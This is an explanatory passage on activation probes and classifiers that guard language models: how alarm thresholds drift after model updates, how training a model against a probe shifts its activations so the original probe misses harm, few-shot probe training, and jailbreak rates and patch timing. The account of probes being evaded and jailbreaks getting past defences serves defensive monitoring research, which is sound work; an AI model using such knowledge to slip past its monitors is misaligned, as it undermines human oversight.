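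A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe's alarm threshold still works. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the threshold now flags 9% of harmless prompts.

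Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this kind in real models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and left the probe alone. These were two of the largest changes:

| | Mistral-7B: base model to chat model | Mistral-7B chat model: version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |
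| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.01% to 15.12% | About 1% to less than 0.1% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |

Users would quickly complain about the first kind of failure. The second is more dangerous because complaints would fall while the probe missed more than half of the harmful prompts. The Android malware classifiers in the *LAMDA* study declined in the same way.

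Turning a base model into a chat model is a much bigger change than most updates to a commercial chatbot. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases that mostly involved this change. In nine other cases, mostly updates to models that could already chat, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

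A developer can repair the threshold by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a threshold that again flags 1% of them. In the first group, this brought the false positive rate back to within 4% of its target on average, with no new labels. Shire and Kim also tried realignment, which preserved the ranking but often left the false positive rate well off target, so a developer who realigns a probe should also check its threshold.

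Updates cause a further problem if the developer trains the model to lower a probe's harm score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that this training shifts the model's activations so that the original probe no longer detects the harm, although a new probe fitted to the trained model still can. In one example, the model turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, and the new probe scored the word "bomb" highest. Developers who train a model against a probe therefore need to refit the probe before relying on it as a monitor.

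### Teaching a probe a new harm

Probes also need retraining when a developer wants to detect a kind of harm missing from their training data. The developer may have very few examples of that harm, but usually has plenty of harmless text.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this situation with spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

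Having a language model write extra positive examples also helped. Doubling the number of spam examples this way worked about as well as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing it 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's writing style. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

These results suggest that a developer could build a first version of a new probe within hours of finding a few examples. But spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim say that success with spam doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate. A probe built from five examples of a new harm might miss that harm in another format.

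With Anthropic's method, Sharma and colleagues can add a category of harm to the written rules, have a language model generate training texts for it, and retrain the classifiers. They don't need examples of real attempts, but someone still has to think of the harm.

### A rarer patch compared with no patch

Probes are now quick to change, and Google has partly automated their design with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 designs, the final one missed 28% of the rewritten requests, compared with 42% for the selected probe, but it also missed 11% of existing jailbreaks instead of 2%. Finding out what a new design misses takes much longer. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's production system, and their results apply only to the version they tested.

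A defence that needs fewer patches can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose that attackers make a million attempts a month and are as skilled as Anthropic's testers. At the measured rates, they would find about 19 serious weaknesses a month in the first system and 5 in the production system. The average number open at any time is the number found per day multiplied by the days each takes to fix:

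| | Fixed in a week | Fixed in a day |
|---|---|---|
| First system: 19 a month | 4.4 open | 0.6 open |
| Production system: 5 a month | 1.2 open | 0.2 open |

The benefits of rarer weaknesses and faster fixes multiply, reducing the average from 4.4 to about 0.2. The production system's figures are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 28 weaknesses a month. The table's figures also depend on the developer noticing every weakness. One that an attacker keeps private could stay open until the next redesign happens to close it.

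If no patches were needed, every entry in the table would be zero, however slowly the developer worked. An average of 0.2 is almost as good as zero for scams or spam, but for help with a biological weapon it would still mean that a determined attacker could get past the defences for about five days of every month.
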